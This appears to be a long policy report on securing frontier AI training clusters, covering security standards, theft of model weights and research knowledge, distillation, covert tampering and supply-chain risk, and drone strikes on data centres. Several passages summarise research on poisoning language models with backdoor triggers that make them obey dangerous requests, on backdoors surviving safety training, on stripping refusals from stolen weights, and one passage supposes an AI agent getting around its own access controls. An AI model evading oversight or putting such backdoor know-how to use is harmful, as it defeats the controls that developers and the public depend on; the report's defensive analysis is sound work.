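The Foundation for American Innovation started with the standards that companies already use. It surveyed four NIST publications: the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, a large catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, and SP 800-171, which covers contractors that hold sensitive government information. It also examined the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, an auditing scheme called SOC 2, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. To keep the problem manageable, it considered a site that has one owner and one user and is used only to train frontier models. Its main finding was that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which do not include training clusters.

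The clearest difference is in how internal traffic can be protected. In a company data centre, firewalls inspect incoming and outgoing traffic, and internal barriers keep an intruder in one part of the network from easily reaching another. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic never leaves the building. Chips often exchange gradients by writing directly into one another's memory, and Guo and colleagues warned that such transfers can bypass the operating system and lose its protections. Inspecting each message would slow the whole training run, and a barrier between two groups of chips would keep them from working as one machine. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that these networks lack the usual points for inspecting or blocking traffic.

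Ordinary company data centres also have management networks, but in a training cluster the same few systems control thousands of similar machines, so one compromise can spread to all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to give the management network their highest level of protection and to restrict who can reach the controllers.

Firmware is hard to secure because it works beneath the operating system. If an ordinary server becomes infected, staff can usually wipe the disk and reinstall everything, but corrupted firmware can survive this. A cluster has firmware in every accelerator, network card and switch, so its owner must trust many more components. Because few suppliers make this equipment, buyers have little power to demand proof that it is secure.

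A checkpoint needs protection against tampering as well as theft, because anyone who can alter it can make the cluster resume from a corrupted state. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints or their integrity.

Shutting down a large training cluster to investigate an intrusion is expensive. The University of Bath took its £1.2 million machine offline for nine days in 2020, and when Davenport and colleagues restarted it they still did not know which flaw the attackers had used. The estimated $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2, spread over five years, comes to about $20 million a day, so nine idle days would waste about $180 million. Managers would be under great pressure to restart before the investigators had finished.

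The remaining gap is in protection against side channels such as radio emissions. Current standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified sites, because few ordinary companies have an enemy willing to make the effort that such an attack requires.

### What carries over

NIST and the Foundation for American Innovation prefer to adapt existing standards with an overlay, which takes an established list of controls and changes those that do not suit a particular kind of system. In May, NIST (2026) published an overlay for supercomputers that adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53. Others, including Thiergart and colleagues, have drafted new standards to defend against state attackers.

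NIST based its supercomputer overlay on the list of security controls for systems whose failure would do moderate harm, whereas the Foundation for American Innovation recommends basing the AI overlay on the list for high-impact systems. The machinery is similar, so the choice mainly reflects how much damage people expect from a failure.

Most routes of attack are familiar as well. In Verizon's data, the most common were software flaws (31 per cent of breaches), deceptive messages (16 per cent) and stolen credentials (13 per cent). The alleged thief in Tianjin claimed to have entered through a compromised remote-access service, and an expert whom Yee interviewed considered the method unremarkable. Strong login checks, prompt updates, separate networks and limits on each employee's access would help protect a training cluster. Guo and colleagues note that ordinary security tools also work on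 the machines at the cluster's entrance, which resemble ordinary company servers.

Familiar measures, such as installing security updates, are not always easy to apply. The organisations that Verizon studied fully repaired only 26 per cent of the most critical flaws in 2025. The University of Bath updated its supercomputer about once a year, because staff had to wait a week or more for running jobs to finish. A training run can last for months, but companies that often interrupt their runs to change the code, as ByteDance does, may have more chances than a university to install updates, if they are willing to take them.

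### Why a company may spend too little

A company could know which measures would protect its cluster and still decide not to buy them. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich argue in the IAPS report that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach may fall on competitors and national security, which economists call an externality.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a security measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a model's theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $10 billion. The expected yearly savings are:

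company: (10% − 5%) × $1 billion = $50 million

society: (10% − 5%) × $10 billion = $500 million

The company would lose $150 million a year by buying the measure, so it declines, although society would gain $300 million. The company's own loss from a theft would have to reach $4 billion for the purchase to break even. A government could bring the company to break-even by paying a subsidy of $150 million a year or by making it liable for a further $3 billion after a theft. Liability would work only if somebody discovered the theft and the company could pay.

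The result depends on the numbers. If the measure cut the risk only to 9 per cent, society would save $100 million and the company would be right to refuse it. The reduction could be that small against state attackers, whose success rates outsiders cannot measure well. A company whose valuation depends on keeping one model secret might also have much more than $4 billion at stake, and would then buy the measure without encouragement.

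The incentive to protect a cluster also varies with the kind of harm. When a training run halts, the owner pays for most of the lost time, which helps explain why engineers have worked so hard on checkpoints and fast restarts. If someone steals the model, the owner can still sell it, and much of the damage may fall on others. One would therefore expect companies to protect availability better than confidentiality.

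A company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind one that does not. RAND reports doubts about whether voluntary commitments are adequate under this competitive pressure, but warns that overly strict rules could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. In the United States, nobody is clearly responsible for the part of the risk that falls on the public. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the data centre industry is not officially designated as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency has the job of analysing new dangers or leading the response to an attack.

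Better incentives would not solve every security problem. Governments have strong reasons to consider the harm to national security, yet the IAPS report acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even their high-security systems.

### A difference of kind or of degree

People who think the threats differ only in degree can point to supercomputers, which already combined fast internal networks, weak monitoring and powerful management systems. Some supercomputers also hold military secrets, so their operators are used to the threat of spying by states. Staff at a Swiss supercomputing centre judge in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) that the security problems of machine learning are neither unique to the field nor entirely new. Their experience comes from a shared research facility, so it is a weaker guide to a site that a leading state has made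 a top-priority target. Even so, the Foundation for American Innovation's advice to adapt existing standards fits the idea of a difference in degree better than its description of training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure does.

The threats to large AI training clusters arguably differ in kind from those to ordinary data centres. A stolen frontier model can do skilled work for the thief, in as many copies as the thief has chips to run, whereas a stolen customer list only provides information. Ordinary security also assumes that victims can recover. Companies expect some breaches, insure themselves and improve their defences afterwards. If the theft of a superintelligence, or loss of control over one, shifted power permanently, recovery would be impossible and average yearly losses would be a poor guide to the risk. This argument depends on the weakly supported premise that superintelligence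 would bring decisive power.

AI agents are a better reason to call the difference one of kind, because the problem does not depend on superintelligence. Unlike a database, an agent can try to get around its own access controls. Existing standards do cover insiders, but they were written for employees, whom a company can interview, dismiss or take to court. None of that works on an agent, which can also run as thousands of copies at once. Existing standards are a reasonable starting point for networks, firmware and checkpoints, where the difference looks like one of degree, but they give operators much less to start from if the intruder is the model being trained.

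## Theft of model weights and research knowledge

A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal from a training cluster because they are the product of all the compute, data (rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4) and improvements in method that the developer put into training. RAND points out that anyone who wants to reproduce the weights needs all of these, whereas someone who has stolen the file needs only enough chips to run the model and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The chips cost little by comparison, and a thief might work out the architecture from the file itself.

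The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that serves a model to customers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A stolen copy of the weights doesn't include the filters or account checks. It keeps the trained refusals, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, explains that people who hold a model's weights can remove its refusals with further training. The risks resemble those of openly published models, except that closed models are on average more capable, and a thief has none of the legal, commercial or reputational reasons to be careful with them.

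### RAND's list of routes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report in which RAND introduced the OC and SL scales, drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies. The rest were security professionals from industry, independent AI experts, and two specialists in insider threats.

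RAND compiled 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. The list includes routes that RAND found evidence of somebody using against a real system, a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely. The table gives the number of routes in each of nine categories. The right-hand column comes from the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who applied the same categories to research knowledge.

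| Category | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to research knowledge (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising login credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching protected data or networks, including by surveillance | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
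| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** |

With the experts' help, RAND scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, which means RAND considers them likely infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for leading states. A company needs defences against these routes only if it hopes to resist states.

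Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The scores therefore make a complete theft look easier than it is. If a theft took three steps, each with an even chance of success, only one attempt in eight would succeed.

On the other hand, attackers can try again. Suppose that each attempt at a complete theft had a 10 per cent chance and that ten attempts were independent of one another. The chance that at least one succeeded would be:

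1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The 10 per cent figure is invented, since RAND's scores are rough ratings and not percentages. Real attempts are also rarely independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the rest, and a company that notices an attempt can prepare for the next.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that countering it deserves a large effort. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about attacks that involve physical entry, suppliers, human agents or side channels. Most agreed that nobody could be confident how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

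The disagreement about the most capable states is hard to settle because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known attacks would understate the danger. RAND adds that people often estimate the cost of an attack as if the attacker had to develop every tool from scratch, while a state that already has the tools spends far less. AI agents may also have made the scores out of date. RAND defines its classes of attacker by team size and budget, and if agents can do part of a skilled hacker's work, a small team may be able to attempt what took a larger one in 2024. The scores could also be too high, because frontier companies presumably defend themselves better than the average firm RAND assumed, and because most experts commented on only a minority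 of the routes.

### File size as a defence

As the alleged theft in Tianjin illustrates, the size of a model's weights protects them only if the owner limits outgoing traffic. A strict limit need not affect customers much, because much of what a data centre sends them is text, and a billion tokens take up only about four gigabytes. Under such a limit, a thief who could send out ten gigabytes a day unnoticed would need 200 days to copy a two-terabyte model. The defenders would have many chances to notice the theft, and the developer might have released a better model by then.

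This margin shrinks if the thief can compress the weights. In the example above, tenfold compression would cut the 200 days to 20. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger.

A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, and it protects only the site where it applies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the 2024 report covered five settings in which companies have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to customers, and installation on another organisation's premises. A thief would look for the least guarded of them. RAND's main suggestion for reducing this exposure is to let few people read the whole file, since most can work with a model through an interface that lets them run it but resists copying.

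### Why knowledge is harder to guard

Research knowledge lacks the protection that model weights get from their size. In a July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable insights are very compact. Participants in the study's workshop said an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

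A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but research knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, screens and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. Employees who leave for a competitor take those memories with them. Internal AI tools may also leak knowledge. For example, a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal a technique to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it.

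The table reflects this difference. The four categories of ordinary hacking, at the top, contain 15 routes to weights but only 10 to knowledge. Surveillance and other access to protected data, physical access and human intelligence together contain 15 routes to weights and 25 to knowledge. Part of the difference may come from how finely each team divided the subject. But five of the six routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues devised specifically for knowledge involve watching, listening to or talking to people. The 20 experts they consulted consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious category. The experts also rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on mistakes inside the company and require little skill.

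Stolen weights give a thief one model that is useful immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. A thief who had obtained this method before it was published could have made each later model much more useful.

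This makes knowledge especially attractive to a state that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at roughly threefold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate. Imagine a rival whose cluster has one-fourteenth of the leader's capacity, as Horinger's does compared with that of Colossus 2, and whose methods are a year out of date. Its effective disadvantage is:

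14 × 3 = 42-fold

If it stole the missing year of methods, its disadvantage would fall to 14-fold until the leader found new ones. The gain may not last long, because some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before other researchers discover them independently, though others remain valuable for years.

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the knowledge their work requires. This can be more disruptive than restricting access to a file, because research depends on people exchanging ideas. The experts mostly accepted that strong measures were necessary against the best attackers and that they would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the knowledge was valuable enough to justify that burden.

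### Distillation

A rival can distill a model without breaking in, by posing as a customer and training its own model on the answers. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because the new model can reproduce some of the original's abilities without the weights being stolen. Limits on outgoing traffic do little to prevent this, since the answers resemble those any customer receives.

American companies say that Chinese competitors harvest their models' answers on a large scale. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions to do so. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough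 for a single account to pass for a busy customer.

The US government has made the same accusation. The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory. The agencies name six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, and say they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. Some details are unreliable. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released later.

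The Chinese embassy had already dismissed a similar White House memo in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

People disagree about whether distillation counts as theft. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that AI developers often distil models for legitimate purposes. American AI companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own training on copyrighted work. The agencies accept that distillation is useful and legitimate, but object to the scale of these campaigns and the violation of the companies' terms of use.

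A distilled model is also less valuable than stolen weights. The imitator has to pay for its own training, and it can query only the models that a developer offers to customers, not the stronger ones kept for internal use. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

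Blocking distillation completely looks difficult. The agencies advise developers to share information about suspicious activity and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, though honest customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers. Martindale adds that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct questioning. Lawfare describes a market of intermediaries who sell access to American models in China, where customers cannot get it directly. Professors, students, software developers and hobbyists use this market, so it would probably survive even if no AI company bought from it.

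### The public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently, citing reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases, the developer had given the file to outsiders, and someone passed it on without permission.

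The lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence that criminals have not stolen models than that states have not. A criminal would probably sell or publish a stolen model, and the Meta and Mistral leaks quickly became public. A state would keep quiet, and the owner might notice nothing. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that some state has stolen a frontier model at 20 per cent, and the public would hear of such a theft only one time in five. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 17 per cent. If the public would hear nine times in ten, as may be true of thefts by criminals, the same starting estimate should fall to about 2 per cent.

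The known cases at AI companies mostly involve knowledge and business information. Axios reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions that intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to their account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder with encrypted contents in an executive conference room on about 30 September, roughly two days after somebody hid it there. Security footage allegedly showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it. Officials say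 the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint is only an allegation and that the defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. If true, the allegations describe the kind of attack that most worried the experts in RAND's 2026 study, in which an insider collects knowledge from conversations without needing to copy a large file.

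### Would theft make much difference?

Supporters of strong protection fear that theft would spread dangerous AI and speed up a race between states. How likely each outcome is depends on the thief. A criminal group might use a stolen model for its own attacks or sell copies, which nobody could then recall. A state would have more reason to keep the model to itself, so fewer people could misuse it. But the theft could still put pressure on the original developer. A company that believes it has a year's lead can spend several months testing a new model for safety, but it may decide it no longer has time for this if it learns that a rival has the same weights.

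One objection is that a theft might bring only a short lead, because rivals will catch up anyway. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

This objection holds only if the rivals' progress doesn't depend on what they take from the leaders. If the American agencies are right that distillation is central to the Chinese firms' strategy, better protection would slow those firms down. But the agencies have an interest in calling distillation central, and the published evidence doesn't show how much of the progress came from it and how much from the firms' own engineering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, but they count distillation among these. They also note that people disagree about whether the spread of general improvements in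 AI harms society.

Others doubt that a company can stop a determined state from stealing model weights that are in daily use. Severe breaches at other well-defended organisations support this view. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the victims. RAND also cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A developer may also have to worry about its own government if the country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic organisations.

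But imperfect security can still delay theft. In the earlier example, an attacker who made ten attempts with a 10 per cent chance each had a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 2 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 18 per cent, though with a hundred attempts it would rise to 87 per cent. The sceptics are therefore probably right about a persistent state with unlimited time, but the defenders may be right about the months in which a model is far ahead of its competitors.

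Delaying theft helps less when a model is dangerous because of what it can do, rather than because it is ahead of other models. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would remain just as dangerous after better models had replaced it. Its owner would have to guard the weights for years, even after the model stopped earning money.

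## Covert tampering with training and the supply chain

Someone who tampers with a training run needs the owner to keep using the altered model or machine, because that use is what causes the harm. Secrecy matters more than it does for a thief, who only needs a copy of the model, because an owner who discovers tampering can often go back to a clean checkpoint or replace the machine. Limits on outgoing traffic do little to stop tampering, since nothing large has to leave the building.

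A saboteur might want to slow a project down, degrade the model it produces, or plant a backdoor, also called a trojan. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. To slow a project, a saboteur only has to keep the staff looking for the problem in the wrong place. A backdoor has to survive the rest of training and go undetected in every test before release.

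The best-documented case of slowing a project with false results comes from nuclear research. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware dating from 2005 that altered the output of high-precision calculation software. Researchers at the security firm Symantec confirmed that it targeted simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*. As a simulated bomb approached the point of a chain reaction, the malware showed engineers falsely low figures, so a sound design could look like a failure. The physicist David Albright thinks errors of 1 to 5 per cent would not have seemed unusual. The malware also spread across the internal network, so repeating the calculation on a second computer would produce the same wrong answer.

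AI researchers make similar decisions when they try a new method on a small model and keep it if the score improves. False scores could lead them to drop good methods. However, an AI company can try its finished model on real tasks, a check that Iran probably lacked. Albright believes that by 2005 the Iranian programme relied on simulations without physical tests. Trying the finished model would reveal that it was weak, though not necessarily why, and the company would already have lost the months of training.

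### Points of entry

The first four rows of the table follow categories in NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres, and the last row adds building equipment.

| Point of entry | What an attacker would alter | Likely harm | Why it might go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents, or examples written by contractors | Hidden behaviour, or a poorer model | Nobody can read all the data, and the model acts normally without the trigger |
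| Borrowed models and software | A downloaded model or code library | Hidden behaviour, false results, stolen passwords | Libraries bring in other libraries that few people inspect |
| Firmware | Built-in code in controllers, network cards and chips | Halted machines, altered data, lasting access for an intruder | It runs beneath the operating system, where most security tools cannot see it |
| Chips | The design or manufacture of a processor | Wrong calculations and a degraded model | Ordinary defective chips miscalculate too |
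| Building equipment | Transformers, power supplies, cooling controls | Outages and delay | Such equipment also breaks down by itself, and AI engineers seldom examine it |

Training data is the easiest of these to reach, because much of it comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's standard training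 data was:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Gibberish is a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a smaller Meta model during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model complied with these requests when the trigger was present and otherwise refused them as usual. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

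It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models, which have many more than 13 billion weights and go through more stages of training. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain the pattern.

Attackers can get into many companies at once through third-party software. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, in which someone planted a malicious package among the components it depends on. They also report a significant rise in malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face. Frontier developers train their main models themselves, so a downloaded model probably poses the most risk to them when used for supporting jobs, such as filtering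 training data.

### Telling sabotage from a fault

An attacker could hide deliberate failures among accidental ones, because hardware in a large cluster breaks down every day. Meta's training run on 16,384 chips averaged about eight failures a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would average about 47, and chance alone would typically move the daily count by about seven in either direction. Two deliberate failures a day would not stand out from that variation. Over 54 days they would total 108, about twice the typical chance variation for the whole period (√2,557 ≈ 51), so a careful operator might notice them. But the operator would need to know the normal rate precisely, which is difficult with new chips and constantly changing code.

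Silent data corruption is a closer match for tampering, because the training run continues. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that on machines with this defect, the training loss, the measure of error that engineers watch, stayed similar while the weights drifted from their correct values. The size of an error is also not a reliable guide to how much harm it will do. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, whereas others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

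Some defences don't depend on knowing what caused an error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced calculation errors into models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Their detector flags a suspicious update, and the cluster repeats the last training step. This works well when a chip errs occasionally, but it would do little against altered software that gives the same wrong answer every time. Comparing machines would not help either if all of them had the same alteration, as fast16's victims did.

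Knowing what natural errors look like might help investigators recognise sabotage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million hours of simulation to catalogue the patterns of wrong results that faults produce in a data-centre chip. Errors that fit none of these patterns would be suspicious, though a capable saboteur could try to imitate the patterns.

Even when sabotage is proven, the saboteur may remain unknown. More than 20 years after fast16, analysts can only infer that the United States, Israel or an ally wrote it, based partly on a reference to it in a leaked US National Security Agency tool. A government that hopes to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate would need to identify the saboteur sooner and with more certainty.

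### The Gladstone report and the cost of new suppliers

The strongest public warning about hardware comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which considers how the US government might build superintelligence. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI warn that using existing suppliers would risk "embedding CCP [Chinese Communist Party] trojan horses deep into the data centers".

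They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence and special forces personnel, and toured a data centre with some of them. Their most concrete evidence concerns dependence on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, the small processors administrators use to control servers. They also write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could be used for sabotage, and cite a news story for their claim that some Chinese-made transformers contained back-door electronics.

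ASPEED's market share indicates how many machines an attack on one supplier could reach, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack. Harris and Harris say only that China should be expected to target the company. They blacked out many of the passages on methods of tampering, so readers cannot judge whether the hidden evidence is stronger. The IAPS report also describes tampering before installation as a neglected threat. It considers Chinese-made components especially risky but notes that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. The case that the supply chain is exposed is therefore fairly good, but there is little public evidence of actual implants in AI data centres.

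Replacing the suppliers would be slow. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from mining to final installation. They expect moving production to the United States or its allies to take years, and many important components already had waiting lists of several years in 2025. American chip factories alone would not solve the problem, because almost all the capacity for packaging chips, the step that joins processors to memory, was in Taiwan.

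Switching to new suppliers to avoid sabotage could cause a long delay, which is part of what a saboteur wants. If switching would set a project back by 24 months and successful sabotage would set it back by 12, the project would do better to accept the risk, even if sabotage were certain, as long as delay were the only harm. The comparison changes if an attacker could plant a backdoor in a system that a country relied on for its defence, because the length of the delay would then be a poor measure of the damage.

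Partial measures avoid some of this dilemma. Harris and Harris propose a simple American controller chip that outsiders could easily audit and that the government would guarantee to buy. Meanwhile, buyers could make suppliers disclose where their controllers come from. IAPS wants governments to map the dependence on Chinese components before trying to end it. Starting with the controllers makes sense because they are cheap compared with the servers and give unusually deep access to them.

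### What TrojAI found about hidden behaviour

A company that cannot keep every attacker out might still find a backdoor by examining the finished model. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of doing this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Testers built collections of clean and tampered models, then ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

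Two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew.

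In one test on language models, the four best detectors scored a perfect 1.0. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would earn 0.5. The triggers in that test worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly what guessing would earn. That sample is small, and in an earlier test on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

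An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker. A trigger that works one time in five has about an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

False alarms persisted because clean models develop similar weaknesses by accident. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models used to tune them. Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, and a defender who tries cannot be sure that nothing is left. Reese and colleagues also describe earlier research in which backdoors survived ordinary safety training. Training a model against bad behaviour sometimes made it recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

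These results are an imperfect guide to frontier models. Reese and colleagues list several gaps in their work, including models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models and AI agents. But TrojAI concentrated on buyers who receive a finished model and know little about its training. A frontier developer has the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and could search them for where a suspicious behaviour appeared. That should make detection easier if the developer has some reason to suspect the model and the records are sound.

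### The public record

Attacks through suppliers have reached frontier AI companies. In May 2026, a compromised open-source library infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and the intruders took some credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered its software. The company had been introducing protections that would have blocked the download, but these two devices did not have them yet.

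Another attack, through a library called LiteLLM, hit Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Someone with that kind of access might also be able to alter training data, but the reported harm was exposure.

No sabotage of a frontier training run appears to have been publicly confirmed. The nearest case is at ByteDance, which dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training, Fortune (2024) reported. ByteDance later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because of unhappiness with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company said the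 interference affected a research project but no official ones. It also called online claims of 8,000 affected chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars exaggerated, Marketing-Interactive reports.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that states have not tried. Someone uploaded a copy of the fast16 malware to a public malware database in 2017, 12 years after its creation, and it went unnoticed for two more years. Analysts did not work out its purpose until 2026.

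## Physical attacks on data centres

An air strike on a data centre is hard to keep secret, because customers lose service and pictures of the damage soon circulate. The public record is therefore much fuller than for theft or tampering, though nearly all of it dates from 2026. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the March strikes on three Amazon sites as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. By late October, air attacks had also damaged sites in Ukraine and Russia.

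### The Gulf in March

After the United States and Israel bombed Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. On 2 March, Amazon's cloud division said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, but not beyond it. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

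In September, Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that existed only at two of the three sites. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

It is unclear to what extent Iran was targeting data centres. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and aimed to establish how such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. According to Amazon, however, Bahrain was the only site the drone missed. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim. The US military runs some work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks, but Kahn could not establish whether the strikes affected any of it. Iran's later threats were clearer, and in October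 its security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Ukraine and Russia in September and October

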